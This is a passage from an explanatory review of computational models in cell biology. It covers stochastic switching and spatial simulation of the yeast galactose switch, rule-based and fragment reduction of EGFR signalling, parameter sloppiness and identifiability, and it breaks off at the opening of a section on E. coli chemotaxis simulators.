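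The infinite value arises partly because the formula treats copy numbers as continuous, and the coherences agree at low frequencies. A later reaction that responds slowly would average out the fast fluctuations in either case. But the reduced model can also give too low a value. In a model where ribosomes bind mRNA and make protein from it, the full version gave 1.26 bits per unit time and the reduced version gave 0.0043, about 300 times lower.

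Marmolejo Lozano and colleagues also found a network that the rigorous reduction can handle correctly, in which mRNA leaves the nucleus before the cell makes protein from it. The reduction preserves both the coherence and the information rate if the nuclear mRNA is short-lived because it breaks down quickly. If it is short-lived because it leaves the nucleus quickly, the reduction again gives the wrong coherence, even though the timescales are just as well separated.

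## The galactose switch in yeast: small numbers of molecules and their positions

Budding yeast prefers glucose, and it makes the proteins for using galactose, another sugar, only when glucose is gone and galactose is present. The network that controls this switch is a good test for simulation methods because its copy numbers vary so widely. Galactose can reach hundreds of millions of molecules per cell, while each gene exists as a single copy.

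Pairs of the activator Gal4p sit on the DNA in front of the galactose genes and start the copying of those genes into RNA. Pairs of the repressor Gal80p block Gal4p inside the nucleus. Once the sensor Gal3p has bound galactose, it holds Gal80p in the cytosol, the fluid outside the nucleus, which leaves Gal4p free to act. The transporter Gal2p lets galactose through the cell's outer membrane, and the enzyme Gal1p begins to digest it.

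Gal4p switches on the genes for all four other proteins. Two of these proteins create positive feedback loops: more Gal3p traps more of the repressor, Gal80p, and more Gal2p brings in more galactose for Gal3p to bind. Gal80p creates a negative feedback loop because it represses every gene in the set, including its own.

Ramsey, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Dual feedback loops in the GAL regulon suppress cellular heterogeneity in yeast*, combined a rate-equation model of this network with experiments. They moved yeast from raffinose, a sugar that does not trigger the switch, to galactose, and tracked a fluorescent reporter. Half the normal cells had responded after 1.60 hours, compared with 2.72 hours for a mutant without the Gal3p and Gal80p loops, according to the BioNumbers database entry *Time scales for half of the cells to respond*. For a while, the mutant population was split between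 cells that had responded and cells that had not. A rate equation gives one curve for all cells that start in the same state, so it cannot produce such a split without an added source of variation.

Normal cells can also split into an "on" group and an "off" group in some sugar mixtures. Venturelli, El-Samad and Murray, in *Synergistic dual positive feedback loops established by molecular sequestration*, attribute this to bistability rather than randomness alone. However, *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* describes the normal network's memory of past conditions as weak. Its experiments used a strain that makes Gal80p constantly and has memory over a wider range of galactose concentrations.

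### Why a stable state eventually flips

Kaufmann, Yang and colleagues (2007), in *Heritable Stochastic Switching Revealed by Single-Cell Genealogy*, watched yeast cells switch state in a constant environment. They disabled the negative loop and grew the cells in conditions where only one positive loop worked. Cells that started "off" turned on at random, with exponentially distributed waiting times and a rate of 0.12 switches per generation, or roughly one per cell per day.

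A switch controlled by the copy number n of one slowly changing protein shows why a rate equation misses this. The cell makes the protein at rate f(n) and loses it at rate g(n), so dn/dt = f(n) − g(n). The switch has a low stable state at n₀ and a high one at n₁, with a threshold n* between them. Between n₀ and n*, loss exceeds production, so in the equation n falls back to n₀ and stays there unless something outside the switch disturbs it.

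In the CME, the next event is production with probability f/(f + g) and loss with probability g/(f + g). Production can win several times in a row, and if it wins often enough, n reaches the threshold. The odds against each upward step multiply, which gives an average wait of about

$$T\approx T_0\,\exp\!\left[\int_{n_0}^{n_*}\ln\frac{g(n)}{f(n)}\,dn\right],$$

where T₀ depends only weakly on the number of molecules. If loss is typically twice as likely as production, the exponential factor is 2¹⁰, about 1,000, for a threshold 10 molecules away and about a million for one 20 molecules away. A cell with twice the volume at the same concentrations has twice as many molecules to climb through, so the factor is squared.

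A biochemical switch can be very stable with few molecules. In *Stability and noise in biochemical switches*, Bialek calculated that a difference of 25 molecules between the two states could be enough for a switch to flip in milliseconds when triggered but otherwise hold its state for years. He estimated that real reaction schemes would need roughly 100 molecules. This matters for proposals that such switches store memories at synapses.

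Bialek's derivation uses the Langevin equation, which is adequate for order-of-magnitude estimates in a small switch but becomes unreliable as the number of molecules grows. It replaces ln(g/f) in the formula with 2(g − f)/(g + f). When loss is three times as likely as production, these are 1.10 and 1.00, and over 100 molecules the difference makes the predicted wait about 19,000 times too short. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, review calculations of this kind and warn that the error of the diffusion approximation, which treats copy numbers as continuous, usually grows exponentially with population size. The Langevin equation's switching times can therefore get worse in larger systems even as its description of everyday fluctuations improves.

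Simulations support the exponential rule for some switches. Warren and ten Wolde (2004), in *Chemical models of genetic toggle switches*, used the SSA to simulate two genes that repress each other. The average lifetime of a state grew as N^α e^(bN), where N is the mean number of regulator molecules and α and b are fitted constants. The switch was orders of magnitude more stable when the DNA was arranged so that the two repressors could not bind at the same time.

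But the rule depends on how a flip begins. In a model with higher protein numbers and no pairing of the repressors, *Stability and multi-attractor dynamics of a toggle switch* (2011) found that the lifetime grew only linearly with protein number. *Stochastic Simulations of Genetic Switch Systems* treats a switch in which a protein is nearly always bound to the gene and must fall off before the switch can flip. The lifetime then depends on the rate of unbinding as well as the number of proteins.

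Protein production in bursts also makes flips more frequent. One RNA molecule usually yields many proteins before it breaks down. Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Wingreen (2007), in *Exponential sensitivity of noise-driven switching in genetic networks*, tested the effect of leaving bursts out of a model of a switch in which a gene's protein stimulates its own production. With proteins appearing one at a time, the predicted wait before a flip was up to nearly 10,000 times too long. Adding bursts of a fixed size corrected the variance in protein number but still gave the wrong wait. Only bursts of random size, with the right distribution, reproduced the full model.

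Bursts probably explain the yeast flips too. Kaufmann and colleagues reproduced their data with a model in which Gal80p appears in bursts averaging 1,200 molecules and a cell switches on when its Gal80p level falls below a threshold. With bursts that large, the number of independent random events is much smaller than the number of molecules. The model also explains why mothers and daughters that both flipped tended to do so at nearly the same time, with a correlation of 0.87. Mother and daughter share the protein left over from the last burst, which takes several generations to dilute.

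### Treating the sugar and the genes differently

The SSA would capture all of this randomness, but most of the computing time would go to simulating galactose. *Hybrid CME–ODE method for efficient simulation of the galactose switch in yeast* (Bianchi, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) kept the SSA for gene expression and used rate equations for the sugar, while still treating the cell as well mixed. The hybrid method ran 10 to 50 times faster than simulating every reaction stochastically.

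The reduction in computation matters even more once molecules have positions. *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity* (Wu, Spindler and colleagues, October 2026) describes a spatial version with 39 species and 75 reactions in a yeast cell of 35.7 femtolitres. It uses the RDME with cubes 28 nanometres wide. The medium outside the cell contained 11.1 millimolar galactose, and at that concentration the cell would hold about 240 million galactose molecules, or 150 per cube. Even with a diffusion constant of only 1 square micrometre per second, which is far too low for a small sugar, these molecules would make nearly 2 trillion jumps between cubes per second of simulated time.

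Wu and colleagues therefore gave positions to the genes, RNAs and regulatory proteins but not to galactose, which diffuses so quickly that differences in its concentration across the cell soon disappear. The two halves of the model exchange data once per second of cell time:

1. The RDME runs for one second, using the latest galactose concentration.
2. The program counts the Gal1p and Gal2p molecules and gives these numbers to the rate equations.
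3. The rate equations work out how much galactose Gal2p has let in and how much Gal1p has converted.
4. The program uses the new galactose concentration to reset the reaction rates in the RDME.

The last step is needed because of one reaction that involves both halves, the binding of galactose to Gal3p. Written in full, it needs a molecule of each in the same cube. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a reaction of Gal3p alone:

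$$\text{Gal3p}+\text{galactose}\xrightarrow{\;k\;}\text{Gal3p*}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \text{Gal3p}\xrightarrow{\;k'\;}\text{Gal3p*},\qquad k'=k\,[\text{galactose}]$$

Gal3p* is the sensor, Gal3p, with galactose attached. Each Gal3p molecule still switches at a random moment and at the right average rate, but the program no longer has to track the galactose. This loses little accuracy, because the few galactose molecules that bind Gal3p barely change the supply. Random variation in the population of 240 million galactose molecules is also tiny, around 0.006% if it follows a Poisson distribution.

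Choosing which molecules to treat as random in a hybrid model is a matter of judgement. In their cell-cycle model, Ahmadian and colleagues simulated RNA randomly and protein deterministically, because yeast has only 5–10 copies of each relevant mRNA but 500–5,000 of each protein. In the galactose network, treating all proteins deterministically would remove the random variation in when individual Gal80p molecules reach a gene, so Wu and colleagues simulated the regulatory proteins randomly.

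### Which spatial details changed the result

Wu and colleagues took the cell's shape and main compartments from electron tomography, which reconstructs a frozen cell in three dimensions from images taken at many angles. They then added details one at a time. They first compared the well-mixed hybrid with a spatial model that had a nucleus, a vacuole and mitochondria but no chromosomes, using the same basic rate constants in both. In the spatial model, the *GAL2* gene was active more often from 7.2 minutes onward, and the outer membrane had more transporter from 12.3 minutes onward.

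The repressor was less effective when the simulation included molecules' positions. A single Gal80p pair takes about 16 seconds on average to find the *GAL2* gene again after leaving it, whereas in a well-mixed model the search takes no time. Molecules also need to find a pore to enter or leave the nucleus, and entering takes longer because the cytosol is about seven times larger than the nucleus. Wu and colleagues estimate 11.03 exits per minute for each molecule in the nucleus and 1.57 entries per minute for each one outside. The well-mixed model used 500 per minute in both directions. With equal rates, half of the freely moving repressor would be in the nucleus at equilibrium, compared with about an eighth at the estimated rates.

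That comparison makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to space. A well-mixed model with two compartments could use corrected entry and exit rates with almost no extra computation, and this might recover part of the effect. Wu and colleagues also argue that repression is rarer because only repressors in the same cube as the gene count towards the propensity of the repression reaction. By itself, this should make no difference on average, because a smaller cube contains fewer repressors but each one reacts faster in the smaller volume. Space does slow the reaction when molecules take a long time to reach the gene.

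The direction of the effect is specific to this network. Gal4p leaves the DNA about ten times more slowly than the repressor does, so slow searches affect it less. In a network where a gene has to wait for an activator that binds only briefly, the same delays would reduce gene activity.

Adding chromosomes, with each gene at its known position, produced no statistically significant change in *GAL2* activity or in the amount of transporter. The chromosomes in the model fill only 3.2% of the nucleus and slow diffusion by an estimated 3 to 5%. But real chromosomes carry many proteins that the model leaves out, and when Wu and colleagues blocked all the cubes next to the *GAL2* gene, its output stopped. Five runs per model are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. The table gives each protein's increase after 60 minutes in galactose, as a multiple of its starting level.

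| Model | Gal1p | Gal2p | Gal3p | Gal80p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate equations (Ramsey and colleagues) | 4.18 | 6.71 | 3.42 | 1.44 |
| Well-mixed hybrid | 1.85 | 3.26 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| Spatial hybrid | 7.78 | 11.59 | 5.55 | 4.12 |
| With chromosomes | 10.42 | 13.15 | 3.83 | 4.14 |
| With endoplasmic reticulum as well | 7.81 | 11.07 | 3.54 | 3.71 |
| With competition for ribosomes as well | 4.93 | 6.18 | 1.05 | 2.54 |

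The endoplasmic reticulum had a clearer effect. It is a network of membranes where the cell makes proteins destined for its outer membrane, including the transporter Gal2p. When Wu and colleagues allowed only ribosomes attached to the reticulum to make Gal2p, the share of *GAL2* RNA being translated at about 15 minutes fell from 93% to 73%, and less Gal2p reached the outer membrane. The amount of galactose inside the cell did not change significantly.

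Further simulations tested the effects of ribosome number and position separately. Reducing the number of ribosomes available for Gal2p from about 346,000 to 7,833, while keeping them randomly scattered, greatly reduced the amount of Gal2p. Moving those 7,833 ribosomes to their places on the endoplasmic reticulum raised the amount somewhat, probably because an RNA that leaves one ribosome soon reaches another nearby. The detailed shape of the space inside the membranes made no significant difference.

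The last addition was competition for ribosomes from the cell's other RNAs, which left an estimated 4,256 ribosomes for *GAL2* and roughly halved the amount of transporter in the outer membrane. The ribosome estimate is uncertain because it comes from RNA data that imply 43,788 ribosomes working at the endoplasmic reticulum, more than five times as many as the tomograms showed. A well-mixed model could include a limit on ribosomes, so this effect, one of the largest in the study, does not require a spatial simulation.

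### What the runs cost and left untested

Simulating an hour of cell time takes about 25 hours on one graphics processor. Four processors make it up to 2.5 times faster, but the gain is limited because neighbouring processors have to keep exchanging molecules that cross between their parts of the cell. Better coordination between the graphics processors and the main processors cut the run time from about 10 hours to 6. These long run times explain why there were only five runs of each spatial model, compared with 50 of the well-mixed hybrid.

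The final model comes closest to Ramsey and colleagues' figures for Gal1p and Gal2p, but this is mostly agreement between two models, because Ramsey and colleagues measured only a reporter for Gal1p. The other figures in that row of the table are predictions. The final model also has almost no increase in Gal3p. In a separate set of protein measurements, at ten times the galactose concentration, Gal1p increased about 45-fold and Gal2p about 57-fold. Simulating those conditions in space would have taken too long, so Wu and colleagues used plain rate equations with the same rate constants. The equations gave increases of 56-fold for Gal1p and 45-fold for Gal2p, but overestimated the increase in Gal80p as 30-fold instead of 12-fold. The comparison supports the reaction rates for some of the proteins but does not test the geometry.

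In the simulations, organelles do not move or change shape, and Gal2p diffuses to the outer membrane instead of being carried there in vesicles (small membrane packages), as it is in a real cell. The runs also stop before the network reaches a steady state, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it flips by itself. At the rate Kaufmann and colleagues measured in their modified strain, seeing one flip would take about six days of computing on average, and estimating a rate would require many flips.

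## Growth factor signalling: too many molecular forms and too many unknown rates

Most of the computing time for the galactose network was spent on large numbers of identical molecules. Growth factor signalling is hard to simulate for a different reason, which is that a single protein can take so many forms that nobody can write an equation for each. The best-studied case begins when epidermal growth factor (EGF), a small protein that carries signals between cells, binds to its receptor (EGFR) on a cell's surface. Two occupied receptors pair up and attach phosphate groups to amino acids called tyrosines on each other's tails. Adaptor proteins such as Shc and Grb2 dock at the phosphorylated tyrosines and bring in another protein, Sos. Sos switches on Ras, which starts a chain of kinases, Raf, Mek and Erk, each activating the next. Active Erk helps determine whether the cell divides or specialises.

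A phosphorylation site either carries a phosphate or does not, so a protein with n independent sites has 2ⁿ forms. Vasilescu, Schaff and colleagues (2025) note in *Visualizing mechanistic models by integrating site-specific molecular details into reaction networks* that EGFR has nine tyrosines that can be phosphorylated, which gives 2⁹ = 512 forms. Each of the nine sites can gain its phosphate while the other eight are in any of 2⁸ = 256 states, so there are 9 × 256 = 2,304 phosphorylation reactions and the same number that remove a phosphate.

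Pairing roughly squares the number of forms. Two receptors have 512² = 262,144 combinations, or 131,328 if their order doesn't matter. If an adaptor can bind each phosphorylated tyrosine, each site has three states instead of two. One receptor then has 3⁹ = 19,683 forms, and there are about 194 million different pairs. No cell has that many receptors, so nearly all possible forms are absent at any moment. The same arithmetic applies to CaMKII, an enzyme involved in memory at synapses.

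Earlier models used simplifying assumptions to reduce the number of molecular forms. *Spatio-temporal modeling of signaling protein recruitment to EGFR* lists the usual ones: treating all the tyrosines as one site, phosphorylating them all at once, or allowing only one adaptor at a time on each tail. Such a model is small, but it can't be used to test whether the order of phosphorylation matters or whether two adaptors on one tail affect each other.

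### Rules instead of reactions

Most of those thousands of reactions are the same chemical event in different surroundings. EGF binds to the outside of the receptor, and as far as anyone knows, the phosphates on the inside make no difference to it. Rule-based modelling takes advantage of this by describing only the parts of the molecules that matter for an event. Feret, Danos and colleagues (2009), in *Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems*, write the binding of EGF in a rule language called Kappa:

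$$\mathrm{R}(l,\,r),\ \mathrm{E}(r)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathrm{R}(l^{1},\,r),\ \mathrm{E}(r^{1})$$

R is the receptor and E is EGF. The receptor's site l binds EGF, and its site r binds another receptor. EGF has a single site, also named r. A site without a bond label is free, and the two 1s mark the ends of a new bond. The rule requires a free EGF and a receptor with neither an EGF nor a partner, and joins the two at a given rate. The rule omits the tyrosines, so it applies whatever state they are in. For a receptor with nine tyrosines, this one line replaces 512 reactions. *Specification, annotation, visualization and simulation of a large rule-based model* (Creamer, Stites and colleagues, 2012) uses rules to describe signalling by the ERBB receptors, the family that includes EGFR.

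BioNetGen, an open-source package that Harris, Hogg and colleagues (2015) describe in *BioNetGen 2.2*, uses a similar language and can turn the rules back into an ordinary reaction network. It starts with the molecules present at the beginning, applies every rule to them, adds any new species to the list and repeats until no new species appear. A modeller can then simulate the network with rate equations or the SSA. For the first steps of EGFR signalling, 39 rules expand into 356 species and, according to Vasilescu and colleagues, 3,749 reactions. *Exact Hybrid Particle/Population Simulation of Rule-Based Models of Biochemical Systems* puts the practical limit of this approach at about 10,000 reactions. Some sets of rules never stop producing new species, for instance when proteins can link into chains of any length.

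Network-free simulation applies the rules directly, without expanding them into a full reaction network. A program such as NFsim keeps a record of each molecule present, with the state of its sites and its bonds. It calculates each rule's propensity by multiplying the rate constant by the number of places where the rule could currently apply. It then draws a waiting time and a rule as in the SSA, picks matching molecules at random, changes them, and updates the affected counts. Simulating a cell with 50,000 receptors takes 50,000 receptor records, whether a receptor has 512 possible forms or a billion.

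The computing time and memory needed therefore depend on the numbers of molecules, sites and rules, not on the number of possible species. But the program still simulates every event one at a time, and it uses as much memory for each molecule of an abundant small protein as for each molecule of a rare one. The hybrid particle/population method reduces memory use by keeping counts for abundant species and individual records for the rest.

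### Fragments that obey their own equations

A rate-equation model is faster to run than a network-free simulation, but it seems to need one equation per species. Feret and colleagues found a way to avoid this that introduces no approximation. In a talk about the method, Feret (2010) used a protein with three sites to explain it. The middle site is a switch that must gain a phosphate first, at rate k_c. After that, the left site gains one at rate k_l and the right site gains one at rate k_r, each regardless of the other. With u for unphosphorylated and p for phosphorylated, the two forms whose switch is on and whose left site is still empty obey

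$$\frac{d[upu]}{dt}=k_c[uuu]-k_l[upu]-k_r[upu],\qquad \frac{d[upp]}{dt}=k_r[upu]-k_l[upp].$$

Adding the two equations makes the k_r terms cancel. Writing [up?] for the sum, where the question mark stands for either state, gives

$$\frac{d[up?]}{dt}=k_c[uuu]-k_l[up?].$$

This equation for the left site is exact and does not involve the right site, which has its own equation of the same kind. Feret and colleagues call partly specified molecules, such as up?, "fragments". This small example has five forms and five fragments, so there is no reduction. With ten outer sites instead of two, 1,025 forms would reduce to 21 fragments.

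The fragments lose the correlation between the left and right sites. Suppose all three rates are 1 per second and 100 molecules start with no phosphates. After one second, 12.9 molecules on average have all three phosphates. This number cannot be calculated from the fragments alone, only estimated. Treating the left and right sites as independent once the switch is on gives 11.0, which is too low because molecules whose switch turned on early have had more time to fill both sites. The fragment equations still give the exact number of molecules with the left site filled, because no reaction in the model depends on the left and right sites together.

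For a real set of rules, a program determines which sites must stay together. If a rule checks the state of one site and changes another, any fragment that includes the second site must include the first. If the check involves a neighbouring protein, the requirement extends across the bond. The program also removes conditions that make no difference. For example, it drops the requirement that site r be free from the rule for EGF binding, because in this model receptors cannot pair before they bind EGF.

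The 356 species of the early EGFR model reduce to 38 fragments. A larger model with 66 rules has about 10¹⁹ possible species, which reduce to about 180,000 fragments. Solving the fragment equations gives the same fragment concentrations as solving the full set of rate equations and then adding up the species, whatever the rate constants. An earlier exact reduction of the same general kind, in *Exact model reduction of combinatorial reaction networks* (Conzelmann, Fey and Gilles, 2008), started from 5,182 equations for EGF and insulin signalling.

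The proof applies to rate equations, and Feret's talk listed a version for random simulation as an open problem. The size of the reduction also depends on how many sites the rules treat as independent. If the left site filled twice as fast when the right site was already full, the model would need two rules instead of one, and the two sites could no longer be separated. Biologists often leave a site out of a rule only because they have no evidence that it matters. New measurements could show that it does, which could make the fragments larger and more numerous.

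### Loose parameters and tight predictions

Every rule also needs a rate constant, and biologists have measured few of them in living cells. The standard example is a model by Kevin Brown and colleagues of PC12 cells, a line of rat cells. EGF activates Erk briefly in these cells, while nerve growth factor (NGF) keeps it active for a long time, after which the cells start to resemble neurons. Brown and colleagues fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, but the 95% confidence interval of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model's predictions for some new interventions were precise, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

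This happens because parameters can compensate for one another. An enzyme that follows the Michaelis–Menten law with a K_M of 100 and a maximum rate of 10 works at a rate of 10 × 1/(100 + 1) = 0.0990 when the substrate concentration is 1. Doubling both constants gives almost the same rate, 20/201 = 0.0995, whereas doubling only the maximum rate doubles the result. Data at low substrate concentrations therefore determine the ratio of the two constants precisely but barely constrain either constant on its own.

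Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested whether whole models behave like this. They measured how far the concentrations y of all the species move when the parameters θ move away from their published values θ*:

$$\chi^2(\theta)=\frac12\left\langle\left(\frac{y(\theta,t)-y(\theta^*,t)}{\sigma}\right)^2\right\rangle,\qquad H_{jk}=\frac{\partial^2\chi^2}{\partial\ln\theta_j\,\partial\ln\theta_k}$$

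The angle brackets denote an average over species, experimental conditions and time, and σ is the largest value each species reaches. Each eigenvector of H is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy. The distance one can move along a combination before the behaviour changes by a given amount is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue.

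"Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models" examined 17 published models of cell cycles, daily clocks, metabolism and signalling, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest direction was more than 1,000 times as long as the stiffest. By this approximation, matching the effect of a 1% change along the stiffest combination would take a change by a factor of more than 20,000 along the sloppiest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no obvious cutoff separated the important parameter combinations from the unimportant ones.

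More data of the same kind would not help much. Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed that each model could fit its data perfectly and that there were 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%. They calculated that most of the models would still have many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%.

Measuring the parameters one by one is less efficient than fitting them to data from the whole system. The PC12 model was used to predict how Erk activity changes over time after a dose of EGF when a drug blocks PI3K, a kinase on a side branch of the pathway. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect this prediction. To make it about as precise as the original fit did, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%, and even one such measurement would be difficult in a living cell. If 23 were measured that well but the rate at which Raf activates Mek were known only to within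 a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be useless. The same is true for about 18 of the 24. The 68 original data points worked better because they came from the whole system and so constrained the stiff combinations of parameters directly.

This partly answers the worry that a fast optimiser such as that of Vilar and Saiz may settle on the wrong set of rates. Any set that fits the data is good enough for predictions that depend only on the stiff combinations. But sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce it. They also found that the eigenvalues still covered five orders of magnitude when all the rate constants and concentrations in the PC12 model were set to one, so the difference between fast and slow reactions does not fully explain sloppiness.

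### Taking parameters to their limits

If most combinations of parameters have no visible effect, a smaller model should be able to do the same job. The difficulty is that a sloppy combination usually involves many parameters at once, so one cannot simply delete it. Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, remove them by pushing parameters to extreme values:

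1. Choose the outputs that the model must reproduce, and find the combination of parameters that affects them least.
2. Change the parameters along that combination, correcting the direction on the way so that the outputs change as little as possible, until some of the parameters head towards zero or infinity.
3. Take that limit in the equations, which leaves a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the new model to the outputs of the old one, and start again.

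A typical limit in the PC12 model sends a maximum rate k and its K_M to infinity together while their ratio stays fixed:

$$\frac{k\,[A][B]}{K_M+[A]}\ \longrightarrow\ \left(\frac{k}{K_M}\right)[A][B]$$

Here B is the enzyme and A its substrate. The limit means only that the outputs would look the same if the constants were infinite. The procedure yields the Michaelis–Menten law when applied to a single enzyme in full mass-action form, without a biochemist having to notice that binding is fast.

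The PC12 model can be made smaller if it has to reproduce less. Transtrum and Qiu started with 48 parameters, relaxed the requirements in stages, and reduced the model further at each stage.

| What the reduced model must reproduce | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| All species, in the original experiments | 18 |
| Only the species that Brown and colleagues measured | 12 |
| Only Erk, after EGF or NGF | 6 |
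| Only Erk, after EGF | 4 |
| The rough shape of Erk's rise and fall after EGF | 2 |

The version with 12 parameters has 6 differential equations. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, count 29 in the original. Other papers count 32, or 15 independent ones, since the active and inactive forms of a protein add up to a fixed total and one equation can serve for both. The smallest version is

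$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Erk}}{dt}=\theta_1\,\mathrm{EGF}-P\,\mathrm{Erk},\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=\theta_2\,\mathrm{Erk}.$$

P is the scaled activity of the protein P90Rsk. EGF raises Erk, Erk raises P, and P lowers Erk again by shutting off the pathway. P never falls in this version, so Erk always drifts back towards zero. Predicting Erk's final level correctly requires the four-parameter version.

The reduced model is still tied to the chemistry, unlike a curve fitted to the data. θ₁ is a formula that combines 16 of the original constants with the amounts of five proteins. The amount of PP2A, a phosphatase, appears squared in the denominator, so doubling it should cut θ₁ to a quarter. Making that prediction does not require knowing the 48 parameters individually.

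An exact reduction of the same model is less useful. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (2022) reduces the model to 7 variables and 4 parameters with no error, but the remaining variables are the two growth factors and their receptors, free and bound. Erk, the output that biologists care about, is no longer a separate variable. Transtrum and Qiu's method can keep Erk because it accepts small errors. It needs far more computation than simpler approximations, and they had to guide it by hand twice during the EGFR reduction. They estimate that it could handle models with several hundred parameters.

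### Which rates the data can determine

A more common way to deal with unknown rates is to fix most of them at plausible values and fit the rest. Transtrum and Qiu object that the fixed values restrict what the model can do, and that it is hard to know in advance which parameters to fix. Identifiability analysis is meant to help with that choice. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the real data do. *A mechanistic computational model of HGF-VEGF-mediated endothelial cell proliferation and vascular permeability* (2025), which models blood vessel growth under two growth factors, used both tests to choose its parameters before fitting. It counted a parameter as structurally identifiable if either of two programs classified it that way, which is a lenient standard.

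The definition of practical identifiability is still changing. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proves that, under its definition, the parameters are practically identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. This matrix measures how much the data reveal about each combination of parameters and is closely related to H above. It is invertible when none of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. In a sloppy model, an eigenvalue can be nonzero but only a millionth of the largest, so a parameter could pass this test and still be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

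*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) shows how such tests can mislead, using a model of another signalling pathway, JAK–STAT. In this pathway, an active receptor phosphorylates the protein STAT, and STAT molecules then pair up and enter the nucleus. The model has seven unknown parameters and is fitted to two measured curves. The most reliable check is to hold one parameter at a series of values and refit all the others each time. If the fit stays equally good, that parameter's profile is flat and the data do not determine it. Two older methods of selecting parameters kept some with flat profiles, including the pairing rate, the starting amount of STAT and the factors that convert protein amounts into instrument readings. Each method had judged its chosen parameters while holding the rest fixed.

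According to the equations, both curves would be exactly the same if the cell contained twice as much STAT but the pairing rate constant and the conversion factors were half as large. No amount of extra data of this type could distinguish these possibilities, but one measurement of the absolute amount of STAT could.

### When conditions change

Sloppiness can make a model fitted to one set of experiments more likely to fail in the next, because a combination of parameters that had no effect on the old data can have a large effect on the new. In the PC12 model, three of the 18 parameters needed to reproduce every species belong to the branch that runs through PI3K to another kinase, Akt. Brown and colleagues measured nothing on that branch, so their data contain no information about these three. The model with four parameters no longer has the two that describe the response to NGF, and refitting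 it to EGF data would not restore them.

Gutenkunst and colleagues agree that a prediction from a single best fit is worth little. They run the prediction with many parameter sets that all fit the existing data, and trust it only if the results agree. The predictions for Akt would scatter widely, which is a useful warning not to rely on them. The predictions for Erk with PI3K blocked agreed closely, even though the 14 experiments had left every parameter very uncertain. This is a good way to deal with the unknown rates.

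When the list of reactions is wrong, all the parameter sets can agree on a wrong prediction, because they share the same reactions. Gutenkunst and colleagues give the example of a model that has one pathway where the cell has two in parallel. Fitting adjusts the rates of that one pathway until it reproduces the combined effect of both. Transtrum and colleagues defend such rates as effective values that include the influence of whatever the model leaves out, much as a diffusion constant includes the effect of collisions with water. But the comparison holds only while the missing part stays the same. A drug that blocks the second pathway would change the effective rates, and the model couldn't predict by how much. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) makes a related point with two models of an oscillator, one built from detailed mass-action reactions and the other from just a measured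 response curve. Both produce essentially the same oscillations, so matching the data can't show that the detailed mechanism is right.

Using several models at once is one way to allow for doubts about the reactions. *Increasing certainty in systems biology models using Bayesian multimodel inference* (2025) combines the predictions of ten published models of the pathway from EGF to Erk. The models include different parts of the pathway, and some use mass action where others use compressed rate laws. Eight of the ten reduce the binding of EGF to its receptor to a single equation. Where the models disagree, the combined prediction shows more uncertainty than any single model's prediction. But their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of a drug that acts on a protein missing from all ten.

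## How bacteria follow a chemical gradient: one pathway simulated at several levels of detail

The pathway that steers *E. coli* towards food controls how the cell swims, so models of it can be tested against swimming behaviour. If a reduced model leaves out something essential, the simulated bacteria should climb a gradient at the wrong speed or not at all. Models of growth factor signalling are harder to judge, because modellers mostly have to check their predictions against the levels of a few proteins.

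*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run" of about a second. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. Runs last longer if the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, so the cell drifts up the gradient, a behavior called chemotaxis.

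The signal starts at receptors in the cell membrane, mainly Tar, which binds aspartate, and Tsr, which binds serine. Thousands of them form arrays with the kinase CheA and the scaffold protein CheW. Active receptors switch on CheA, which attaches a phosphate group to the messenger CheY. The phosphorylated form, CheY-P, diffuses to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely, until the protein CheZ removes the phosphate. Attractant turns receptors off, which lowers the level of CheY-P and makes tumbles less frequent.

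A slower process, adaptation, then cancels the response. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes methyl groups from active ones. The methylation level therefore reflects the recent concentration, and the cell responds to the difference between that and the present concentration. Sherry, Graf and colleagues (2026) note in *Lattice Ultrasensitivity Amplifies Signals in E. coli without Finely-Tuned Allosteric Interactions* that biologists have worked out the structures of these proteins down to the atom. Biologists can also track swimming cells under a microscope, and few other pathways can be studied in both ways.

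### Following every molecule

The simulator StochSim represents each molecule or complex as a separate software object. In each short time step, it picks one or two objects at random and uses another random number to decide whether they react. *AgentCell* (Emonet, Macal and colleagues, 2005) runs StochSim inside a simulated swimming cell. It updates the cell's position every 0.01 seconds, and StochSim takes about 50,000 steps between updates, so simulating 1,000 seconds of swimming takes about 5 billion steps.

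The timed version of AgentCell treats receptors as independent. A spatial version of StochSim gives each receptor a place in the array and lets its neighbours influence whether it is active. Neither program follows CheY-P through the cell, as particle methods do.

### One slow equation and a few formulas

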